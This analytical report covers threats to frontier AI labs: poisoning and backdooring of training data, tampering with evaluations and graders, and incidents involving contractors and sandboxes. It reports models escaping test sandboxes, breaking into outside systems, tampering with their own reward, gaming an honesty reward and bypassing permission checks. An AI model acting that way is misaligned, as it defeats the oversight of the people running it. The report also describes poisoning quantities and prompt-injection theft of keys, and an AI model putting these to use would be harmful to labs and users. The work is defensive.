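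In another experiment, the company deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments with flaws that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own reward. It had not behaved this badly before the extra training. The experiment shows that faults in training tasks can affect a model's behaviour well beyond those tasks. It doesn't show what an attacker could achieve, because nobody had planted the flaws.

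### The ByteDance intern

One public case of deliberate interference involves an insider at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August. The intern belonged to the company's advertising technology team, Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. In a statement quoted by Futurism, ByteDance said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, but that this had not affected its commercial projects or its large models.

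The size of the damage is disputed. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) describes online claims that the interference affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost millions of dollars, which ByteDance called exaggerated. The headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024) put the damage at $10 million. Figures from social media are not good evidence, and ByteDance had an obvious reason to play down the losses.

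The intern's case suggests that a junior person's permissions can be enough to disrupt training, and a deceived engineer's account might well have broader permissions. But the intern already worked at the company, so the case doesn't show that an outsider can obtain such access by deception.

There are few other public cases. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher who in 2025 planted text in public code collections that the Chinese lab DeepSeek used for training. The planted text let users get around the safety rules of DeepSeek's R1 model. As with stolen weights, the lack of public cases proves little, because neither the victim nor the attacker has much reason to publicise successful sabotage, as Banerjee points out in a separate essay.

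### How little poisoned data a model may need

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

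The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Larger models received proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

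The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, and the 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens. Their share of its training data was therefore:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

The poisoned documents made up about one in every 620,000 training tokens. Earlier work assumed that attackers controlled 0.1 per cent of the data, which for this model would mean around 155,000 documents of the same length. A lab can't rely on the volume of its data to dilute a small amount of poison.

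Getting even 250 documents into a training set takes effort for an outsider, because the lab's collection and filtering discard most of the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text added to a web page has about a 0.13 per cent chance of reaching the final data. At that rate, an outsider would have to tamper with roughly 190,000 pages. Someone with permission to edit the finished dataset can add documents directly, so an engineer's account is more useful to a poisoner than access to the open web.

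The experiment has important limits. Producing gibberish is harmless and easy to spot, and a 13-billion-parameter model is small compared with a frontier model. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German, and further training on clean data gradually weakened this behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in a frontier model.

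### What later studies found

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier study, went further by testing a harmful behaviour and following it through the later stages of training. The researchers poisoned only the initial training data, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands. The backdoor survived this later training. When the trigger appeared, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 93 per cent of test requests, compared with 13 per cent for the smallest (600 million parameters).

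This took far more poisoned documents, about 500,000, or 0.1 per cent of the data. With a less effective trigger, the attack succeeded on 20 per cent of requests at the full amount, but on only 1.4 per cent with 2,500 documents, which is still ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment. The 1.4 per cent figure comes from a single run. The harmful behaviour was much harder to plant than the harmless one. The increase with model size is less reassuring for frontier labs, though nobody has published a test at their scale.

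*SilentCall* (2026) repeated part of the work in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Over 161 runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, so that finding has held up so far. But the model never learned the behaviour, a hidden action by an agent, from fewer than 750 examples. The earlier figure of 250 is specific to one simple behaviour.

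Evidence on whether later training removes a backdoor is mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, deactivated a backdoor from an earlier stage. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* summarises an experiment in which poison made up 0.1 per cent of the data and three of four planted behaviours persisted. Later training may remove a backdoor that a lab doesn't know about, but the lab shouldn't rely on this.

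### A second reviewer for every important change

The two-person rule for access to weights should also cover changes to the code, data and reward environments of an important training run, so that nobody can approve their own change. In the hypothetical case, the stranger could propose a change from the engineer's account but would still need a colleague to approve it. The lab could also send a message to her phone whenever someone submits a change in her name.

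Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes two reviews of code before it enters the company's shared codebases. A person must approve the code, and a Claude model also checks it but can't block it. Anthropic noted that security-relevant code gets reviewed much more consistently than early-stage research code. But early-stage research code can end up in a real training run.

Reviewing every experiment would be too slow. If 200 engineers each change the settings of ten small experiments a day, and each review takes five minutes, the reviews would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 people working full time. A lab can instead let small experiments run without review and require approval when code or data moves into a run that may produce a released model.

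Reward environments need the same treatment, and a lab may build them faster than it can check them. Anthropic had this problem in spring 2026, and in April it froze all changes to the environments in its main training runs for about a month, rebuilt its review process, and required every repaired environment to pass review again before it could return. It is also tightening the rules for dismissing automatic warnings, because its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some. A lab that suspects tampering could use a similar freeze. Someone other than the person who built an environment should decide whether a warning about it is false.

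### Knowing where data came from

A modern training set is too large for anyone to read in full. If the 260 billion tokens in the 2025 study were split into documents of 1,000 tokens each, there would be 260 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding even one of the 250 poisoned ones.

Automatic filters can check more documents but miss some bad ones. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran 158 documents from Poison Fountain, a real poisoning campaign, through a widely used set of data filters. About 110 of the documents were defective, and the filters removed roughly four-fifths of those. Of the 27 documents they kept, 23 were defective. This is a respectable result for filters designed mainly to catch low-quality and duplicate text, but it isn't good enough if a few hundred documents can do harm.

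Anthropic said in February that it ran automatic filters over "much, but not all" of its training data and regularly spot-checked it by hand. It expected to catch most attempts to add blatantly harmful data to fine-tuning, or large amounts of suspicious data to any stage, but said these checks couldn't rule out poisoning. The company was considering whether a Claude model might poison its successor's data, and warned that its safeguards might work less well if a skilled human had poisoned the model.

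A record of changes makes the reviewer's task much smaller. If the lab approved a dataset last week and finds 250 new documents in it today, someone can read all 250. For each batch of data, the lab should record the source, the person who added it, the person who approved it and a checksum. It should keep these records in a log that engineers can add to but not edit. It should also rerun its filters on the final dataset, because the earlier run can't catch anything added afterward.

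These records help less when a huge batch of data arrives at once, or when the data was bad from the start. Souly and colleagues pointed out that labs often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whose staff might include an attacker. The log would then correctly list the contractor as the source. That wouldn't prevent the harm, but the lab could use it to decide which other batches to examine.

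### Signed checkpoints

A lab can protect checkpoints with digital signatures. The training system signs each checkpoint when saving it, using a key that engineers can't access. Before anyone resumes training from the file or releases it, a second system verifies the signature and rejects the file if even one number has changed. The people who run training should not control that second system.

If someone has already poisoned the data, though, the lab will have a valid signature on a poisoned model. Labs also often compress models before release to run on cheaper hardware, and Smith and Ingram warned that this conversion gives attackers another opportunity. The lab should sign the compressed version separately and run its safety tests on both versions.

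### Going back to an earlier state

Anthropic has shown that a lab can undo part of a training run. In February 2026 it discarded three days of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on its model Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, changed the training environments and resumed training.

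Nobody had attacked the run, but recovering from tampering would take much the same steps. Anthropic could work out roughly when the odd behaviour began because it was visible, whereas a backdoor may produce no visible signs. In a 60-day run, going back three days means redoing 5 per cent of the work. If the lab learns on the last day that someone altered the data on day 10, it loses 50 days of work and may be under pressure to release the model anyway.

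The lab needs its change records to decide how far back to roll the model. It also has to restore the data, code, settings and software packages from the same date. If the data were still poisoned, a model restarted from a clean checkpoint would soon learn the same behaviour, and a poisoned package could let the attacker back in.

Old checkpoints are useful only if the attacker couldn't alter them too. The lab should store them where nobody, including administrators, can change or delete them for a fixed period. Keeping old checkpoints conflicts with the advice to keep as few copies of the weights as possible, because a stolen checkpoint from late in training may be nearly as valuable as the finished model. A reasonable compromise is to keep frequent checkpoints for a few weeks and only occasional ones after that, all with the same protection as the final weights.

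### What detection can and cannot find

Ordinary tests are better at finding sabotage than subversion. A model that someone has made noticeably less capable will score worse on standard benchmarks, but Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did not. At the largest size, they averaged 58.5 per cent on a set of general tests, against 58.3 per cent for a clean model. *SilentCall* also reported that the usual measure of error during training did not reveal the poisoning.

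*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) tested how well defenders can find a backdoor's trigger when they have the model's weights but not its training data. The researchers built about 800 poisoned models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and assumed that the defender knew which bad behaviour to look for. Three sophisticated search methods never found the real trigger. A simpler method tried about 24,000 words and word fragments, ranked them by how often they set off the behaviour, and found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, and a lab couldn't know whether its own list included the trigger it was looking for.

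Some poisoned models also became easier to jailbreak in general or had unusual scores on truthfulness tests. A lab that sees either change without an obvious cause should examine what went into the training run.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for models with public weights. The scanner relies on models memorising some of the poisoned text, so the trigger may appear when they generate text freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a different kind of planted behaviour, and only one of 512 generated samples was related to that behaviour. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of tampering, though this result doesn't show that the scanner fails at the task Microsoft designed it for.

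Access to the training data helps a great deal in detecting tampering. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of interest* describes an exercise in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. A lab that has kept its training data is therefore better placed than most outside auditors to investigate its own model. Hughes and colleagues noted that an attacker might delete the poisoned part of the data, which is another reason to store it where engineers can't erase it.

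Because a lab may miss a backdoor, Hu and colleagues also recommend restricting what the finished model can do. The sandboxes and command approvals that limit a misdirected coding agent can stop a backdoored one too, whatever triggers the backdoor. They are much less useful against a model that gives subtly slanted advice, because advice involves no command to block.

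## Protecting evaluations from tampering

An attacker who has tampered with a model may also be able to tamper with the tests that would reveal the changes. Attackers with no interest in training also have a reason to target the people who run evaluations, who need access to a model before its release.

### What a compromised account could change

An evaluation starts with test items, such as questions or programming tasks. Software gives each item to the model, carries out any commands the model issues, and logs each attempt. A grader, which may be a short program, a person or another language model, decides whether the model succeeded. Somebody then turns the grades into a score for the people who decide whether to release the model.

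| Part of the evaluation | What someone with access could do | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Copy them, or replace some of them | The answers end up in training data, or the score measures something else |
| Software that runs the test | Change the conditions of the test | The model looks weaker or stronger than it is |
| Grader | Change the marking rules | Failures count as passes, or the reverse |
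| Logs | Edit or delete records | The lab can't work out what happened |
| Reported scores | Change a number after the test | The lab makes the wrong decision although the test ran properly |
| Access to the model | Use the evaluator's key | An outsider can use an unreleased model |

Even if the engineer in the hypothetical case doesn't work on evaluations, her account may well have access to the folder that holds the test results, because training teams use those results to decide what to change next.

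*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) collects known attacks on tests of coding agents, including leaks of test information, altered checks, and files left over from one test that change the outcome of another. Much of its evidence comes from studies of models that cheat, so the attacker is often the model being tested, but an intruder could exploit the same weaknesses. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), which grew out of a workshop on AI agents in computer security, concludes that benchmarks for such agents "are not yet secure".

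Language models that act as graders can be poisoned like any other model. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which poisoning 1 per cent of a grader's training data greatly inflated the attacker's scores. A lab should therefore review changes to a grader and its marking rules as carefully as changes to training code.

### A release decision that rests on one score

Many labs' safety policies require extra protection for a model that reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, crossing such a threshold triggers requirements for safeguards and further risk assessment. An attacker who can move a model's evaluation score across the threshold can change whether the lab applies these measures.

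Suppose a lab gives a model 200 hacking tasks and requires stronger safeguards if it solves at least 100. The model solves 103. An intruder changes four passes to failures, so the report shows 99. The score has fallen by only two percentage points, but the lab releases the model without the stronger safeguards.

A drop of four tasks would not look suspicious, because a model doesn't perform identically every time. If it had an even chance of solving each task, its total would typically differ from its average by about seven tasks (the square root of 200 × 0.5 × 0.5). Real totals vary less, since a model solves some tasks every time and others never, but a four-task drop could still easily pass for chance. A competitor could also raise a score to delay a model that was fit for release.

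The lab can make this harder by requiring the safeguards for any model that passes 80 or more tasks. The intruder would then have to change 24 grades instead of four, but some models would get safeguards they don't need. Labs also tend to consider several tests and expert judgement, so a single false score may matter less in practice than it does in this example. That protection is weaker if all the results are in one folder that the same account can edit.

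### The sandbox that gave up its credentials

A Russian-speaking criminal group, which Anthropic calls GTG-50020, broke into an AI vendor through an automated evaluation sandbox and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, according to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. Before turning to the AI industry, the group attacked hotel-booking and financial technology companies, and it took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim, hoping to make between $1.5 million and $2.5 million from it.

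The group used malicious instructions to extract the credentials held in the vendor's sandbox. These included the keys that the vendor's live products used to access models from several AI companies. The group then began using the stolen keys to run its own attacks at the vendor's expense.

The group used prompt injection to deceive a machine, exploiting the same weakness that lets a rigged project mislead a coding agent. Phishing training would not have helped, because the attack did not depend on deceiving an employee. The vendor had made the avoidable mistake earlier, when it left valuable keys where its sandbox could access them.

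The group then attacked the thirty companies from the same infrastructure, with small changes for each target. It tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a pre-release Claude model. According to Anthropic, every attempt failed, and the group never got into Anthropic's own systems.

Anthropic is the only source for this account. It could observe the group because the group used Claude, but it would have seen less of any work done with other tools. It also doesn't say how many of the thirty companies the group got into. The case is good evidence that criminals will look for an unreleased model at the companies around a lab, but weaker evidence about how well those companies resist such attacks.

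### Outside evaluators and contractors

Labs use outside evaluators partly because their own staff may overlook problems or feel pressure to release a model. Useful tests require real access, so SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tests pre-release versions as close as possible to the ones the public will use. Anthropic often gives organisations that test hacking ability a version with reduced safeguards, in order to measure what the model can do. Someone who steals an evaluator's key may therefore get an unreleased model with fewer restrictions than customers' versions have.

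Few outside organisations evaluate AI models, as the Frontier Model Forum (2025) observed, so competing labs often share an evaluator. A mistake by one of the evaluator's employees could expose models from several labs.

Claude models broke into real systems from a misconfigured test environment belonging to the testing company Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the break-ins, some dating from April, went unnoticed until a review of 141,006 test runs in July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had been involved in a similar incident at Irregular. These incidents did not involve social engineering, but they suggest that labs and evaluators watched test environments less closely than production systems.

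Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports no evidence that any customer's data leaked. It also says that the typical turnaround for an evaluation is 48 to 72 hours, and that the company may run thousands of simulations in that time. People working to that deadline probably expect urgent messages from the lab, so an impostor could plausibly ask for a key or a change of settings. A lab and its evaluator should agree in advance how to confirm such requests through a separate channel.

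*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps the risks of giving evaluators different kinds of access. The paper, written for the British defence think tank RUSI with Google's support, drew on 39 experts and rated the risk of accidentally exposing evaluation data and results as high. One of its examples is Meta's LLaMA model, which appeared in full on a public file-sharing network after Meta gave it to approved outside researchers in February 2023.

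Data contractors add to the exposure because they may know what a lab is trying to teach its models, as the Mercor breach showed. Hurel and colleagues cite another case, in which a contractor left a folder open to anyone. It contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. There was no evidence of misuse.

Stricter limits on evaluators protect a lab's secrets but make its tests less informative. Hurel and colleagues note that evaluators who can only send questions to a model may miss problems that they would find by inspecting its weights or training data. None of the risk categories in their framework covers an attacker who alters the results, so an evaluator could adopt all the controls they list and still have trouble proving that its scores are genuine.

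### Whether an intruder has falsified a result

Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular have published accounts of their evaluation incidents. Neither these accounts nor the benchmark security studies above describe an intruder falsifying a score. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful falsification would look like an ordinary result.

In the closest case, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July, models it was testing escaped their test environment, broke into Hugging Face's systems and took solutions to a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that models copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. The company found that none of this improved the models' scores.

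The incident therefore exposed test material but did not corrupt the result. At the time, OpenAI automatically monitored most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the evaluations involved. When the company later ran its current monitoring system on the records, it concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face.

### Keeping credentials outside the test

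In August 2026 Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Under these practices, tests run by default in a hardened sandbox that has no internet access and can connect only to the model. The key for that connection stays outside the sandbox. The evaluator checks these settings before every evaluation.

A relay can keep the key outside the sandbox. It is a separate program that adds the key to each request on its way to the model, so malicious instructions followed inside the sandbox cannot expose the key. An intruder could still send requests through the relay during the test, so the relay should accept only the kinds of request the test needs and stop working when the test ends.

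Anthropic also wants evaluators to let the model look for ways out of the sandbox before the real test, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. The model's instructions should state which systems it may access, and a monitor should end any run in which it accesses others.

Evaluators should also confirm that each task has a solution, because a model that can't finish a task may look for an answer elsewhere. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the models discussed on an unauthorised message board.

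Anthropic wrote these practices mainly to contain misbehaving models. They also make an intruder's work harder, but they don't stop someone from editing a score after the test. Nor do they cover the evaluator's ordinary accounts. For those, Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware keys, credentials that expire automatically, and a security assessment before the lab grants access.

Hacking tests are hard to monitor because the model is supposed to attack systems. Irregular explains that existing tools flag most of this legitimate activity, whereas the real incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A lab may detect a stolen key more easily by watching how it is used. If requests come from an unfamiliar network or on a day with no scheduled test, the lab should call the evaluator, whatever the requests contain.

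### Sealing the test items

A lab can keep test questions encrypted until a test begins and let only a few people read them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that developers can train against published questions and tune models to satisfy published graders, "inflating scores without improving robustness". Leaked questions create the same problem, but the lab may not know about it.

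Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for outsiders to spot bad ones, so a lab could publish a sample and keep the rest sealed. It could also hold back a second, unused set of similar difficulty. If a new model does much better on the old set than on the unused one, the old questions may have leaked into its training data.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that uses confidential computing to run the whole test inside a protected area. The evaluator loads encrypted test items and grading code, the lab loads its encrypted model, and neither can read what the other supplied. Only the overall result leaves the protected area. The hardware signs a statement that ties this result to checksums of the model, the code and the items, and a public log records the statement. If someone later changed the score, the signature would no longer match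 it.

The prototype was far too slow for a frontier model. Running a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on a graphics processor without the protection, and was about 110 times slower. Schnabl and colleagues expected suitable graphics processors to cut the overhead to about five times, but models too large for one such processor would still need more work.

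They also had to compress the model to fit it into the protected area. The compressed version scored 51.4 per cent on a general-knowledge test and the uncompressed one 58.9 per cent, though part of the gap arose because the two runs allowed different amounts of text. The gap is nearly four times the change that reversed the release decision in the example, so a lab needs to know which version a signed score describes. The hardware would also sign a wrong result if an intruder altered the grader before the test began.

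### Checking the logs and repeating the test

Most labs can adopt tamper-evident logs sooner than sealed hardware. In such a log, each record includes a checksum of the one before it. If someone edits record 40, its checksum no longer matches the one stored in record 41, and correcting record 41 breaks its link to record 42. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a system that uses this method to record changes to a model and makes undetected edits practically impossible.

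That guarantee depends on where the lab keeps the latest checksum. An intruder who controls the whole log could alter a record and recalculate every checksum after it, so the lab should regularly send the latest checksum to a system that the evaluation team can't change. The method also can't detect a record that was false when the software wrote it.

With reliable logs, a second team can regrade the answers without rerunning the model. If it checks a random 50 of the 200 attempts in the example, it has about a 69 per cent chance of including at least one of the four altered grades. With 24 altered grades, the chance is over 99 per cent. Checking all 200 would find every change, and the extra work is worthwhile for a result this close to the threshold.

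Grading the answers again doesn't help if someone changed the test software so that the model performed badly. The second team should also rerun the most important tests, using its own accounts, its own installation of the software and a separately stored copy of the test items. If both teams download the same altered items from a shared folder, their results could agree but still be wrong. The second team should record its score before seeing the first team's.

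An outside evaluator can act as the second team, which also guards against pressure inside the lab, but this gives another organisation access to the unreleased model. A lab could have its own staff repeat routine tests and bring in the outside evaluator when a result is close to a threshold or the two internal teams disagree.

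## Judging a lab's security from outside

Investors, regulators and customers can't inspect a lab's laptops or read its access logs, so they rely on what the lab publishes and what other people have found out. Neither gives a representative picture of the lab's security.

### Kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company statements | Which controls a lab says it has, and which attackers it doesn't plan for | Outsiders have rarely checked them |
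| Incident disclosures | How a real attack unfolded and which control was missing | The lab knows only about incidents it detected, and usually chooses which of those to publish |
| Share-offering filings | Threats that the company's lawyers think investors should know about | Lawyers write them to limit liability, so they list many risks in little detail |
| Outside tests | That a particular way in was open on a particular date | They cover only what the testers tried, and the testers may have something to sell |
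| Court records | Sworn evidence and, after a conviction, facts that a jury accepted | They cover only suspects whom the authorities caught and charged |
| Press reports | Things a company would rather keep quiet | Sources are often anonymous, and details change in retelling |

A lab that discloses more can look worse than one with weaker security. Suppose one lab has ten security incidents in a year, detects eight and publishes all eight. Another has twenty, detects five and publishes one. The second lab has twice as many incidents, but a reader who counts published ones would think it eight times safer.

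Anyone who compared labs by their published incidents in 2023 would have missed a breach at OpenAI. Early that year, an intruder got into a forum where OpenAI's staff talked to each other and took details of the company's technology from their posts, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu, in *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). The intruder did not reach the systems that store and train models. OpenAI told its staff that April but not the public or the police, because the intruder had taken no customer or partner data and executives didn't think a foreign government was involved.

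Admitting mistakes can also improve a lab's reputation among people who expected worse. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses the report that Anthropic published in August 2026. He wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those Anthropic described, but not that the company would reveal them all. The report therefore moderately raised his opinion of Anthropic, provided the company had not left out the worst mistakes.

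### What Anthropic's August 2026 report admits

The August report covers February to mid-July 2026 and has an appendix on the security of model weights, which the security blog ai.rud.is summarises in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As before, Anthropic aims to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. It adds that no other frontier developer can stop those two groups either. Anthropic's admission about itself is credible because it is unflattering, but its claim about competitors is weaker evidence because it can't inspect their systems.

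The appendix lists ten controls, most of which Anthropic had described before, including hardware keys, allowlisting and two-person approval. The public version redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Readers therefore know that most of the controls have limitations, but they can't tell whether, for example, the allowlist exempts every research engineer.

Incidents make some of the gaps clearer. One Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company did not log, gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. According to ai.rud.is,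 new controls would very likely block the same mistake, but the monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. No attacker was involved in this case, but one who took over such an employee's account might also be able to run agents that nobody was watching.

The report also shows that a company can be wrong about its own controls. For eleven months, a setting intended only for internal use switched off the filters against biological weapons on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. The Next Web reports that the same setting switched off the logging, so the records did not show the problem. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February report. The company has since corrected that report's conclusion and now thinks there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

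Outside vendors vetted the about 50,000 people who had access to those platforms. Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable of the two kinds of weapon-maker it plans for. It thought that, before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. This access let people use models but not copy them. Still, a lab that carefully checks its own applicants may give access to people whom a vendor has barely checked.

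Outsiders can't easily find out which vendors produce a lab's training data. In its answers for Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic said it used various outside companies to produce training data and that further details were proprietary.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, contractors obtained an access key and used it to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic, they worked for data-labelling vendors and got the key through a flaw in a data collection platform. They had access to the model for about two weeks, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's summary says nobody took model weights or customer data or broke into the company's core networks.

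An earlier press account of what appears to be the same incident gives a different explanation. *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a Tom's Hardware article that relies on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a contractor's employee who already had some access to Anthropic's services. Using information from the Mercor breach, the employee worked out the model's online location from the way Anthropic named its other models, then shared the access with a small group. The group gave the model only simple tasks, such as making websites, to avoid attention.

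Both accounts could be true, since the group might have needed a key as well as a location, but they suggest different lessons. A software update can fix a flaw in one platform, whereas the press version implies that information stolen from a contractor helped a second group weeks later. Anthropic has better access to the records, but the press account came first and does not depend on what the company chose to publish. The Tom's Hardware article is not reliable on every detail, since it blames the LiteLLM breach on false security certification, while investigators traced it to the compromised Trivy scanner.

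Neither account describes anyone deceiving an Anthropic employee, so the case is better evidence about contractors' access and about the difference between using a model and having its weights. Once the outside tip arrived, Anthropic could cut off the group, which it could not have done if they had copied the weights. But its monitoring had apparently missed two weeks of unauthorised use of one of its most sensitive models.

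### Tests by outsiders

In October 2024 Anthropic published plans to hire outside testers who would simulate attacks by insiders and through software suppliers. It also planned to plant fake model weights that would set off an alarm if anyone accessed them. No lab appears to have published the full results of such a test, so when a lab says it has been tested, outsiders learn little about what the testers found.

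The closest public substitute comes from Cathedral, a security startup. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises Cathedral's draft report, which the *Washington Post* had reviewed. Cathedral took part in a programme in which Anthropic pays researchers to find flaws. According to the report, Cathedral's AI agents found ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in less than 12 hours, through flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Some of the messages discussed advanced AI models.

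Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it had not reached source code or weights. It added that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12 hours do not cover the whole attempt. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day (*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026).

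Both sides have an interest in how people read the result. Cathedral sells security tools, and one of its founders reportedly took part in a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and not fully disclosing what it had done, while Cathedral said it had kept its data access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the newspaper's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem that many companies share but that Anthropic could have handled better.

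The facts that both sides accept are worrying enough. Details of salaries and job offers would help a fake recruiter write a convincing message, and an attacker can use know-how from discussions of unreleased models without taking any weights. But the test did not start from a deceived engineer's laptop, so it doesn't show how far an attacker could get from there. It also doesn't show that Anthropic's security is weaker than its competitors'. Yildirim mentions a similar "ethical hack" of OpenAI, which exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts, but the two tests had different targets and can't be used to rank the companies.

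Independent reviewers can sometimes see more than the public. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about AI doing research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists unpublished evidence it used, including an internal review and five passages Anthropic had redacted from the public version. A METR employee also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents and found several, some of which the company has fixed. A reviewer could examine weight security in the same way. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports but had not requested one for the August report.

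### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

In late 2025, a public argument began over whether Anthropic was meeting its own security standard. Anthropic had promised to protect its models against corporate espionage teams. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this must include any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres run Claude. If a senior executive at one of those companies approved stealing the weights, the team could get physical access to the machines. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty, because it is extremely hard to protect a computer from someone who can physically handle it.

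Two of these steps have good support. Anthropic's February 2026 report lists all three companies' cloud services among the places where its models run. Stricter hosting exists, since Anthropic also has a government version that runs in Amazon's separate clouds for classified work. Anthropic had also published a paper on what it would take to protect a model from the owner of the hardware. Habryka inferred that most of those measures were not yet standard in data centres, but he had no inside knowledge of the arrangements at any of the three companies.

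Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied in the same discussion that the company applied its ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments without exception. Habryka asked whether this meant that even an executive at a cloud provider could not get the weights extracted. According to Habryka's summary, Clinton replied briefly that a change in May 2025 had removed sophisticated insiders from the standard.

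Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, made the same argument at greater length. He counted people with authorised access at a partner company as insiders, citing a US government definition that he thought supported this. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft. His main concern at that stage was terrorists, alone or in small groups, and he did not think such a theft added much to that risk.

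Habryka replied that almost everyone he had asked understood "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He thought Karnofsky's reading would put 2,000 to 3,000 people in the excluded group, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected. Karnofsky answered that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. But as Habryka pointed out, the policy defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights. A technician may be able to reach such a machine without permission to read the model on it.

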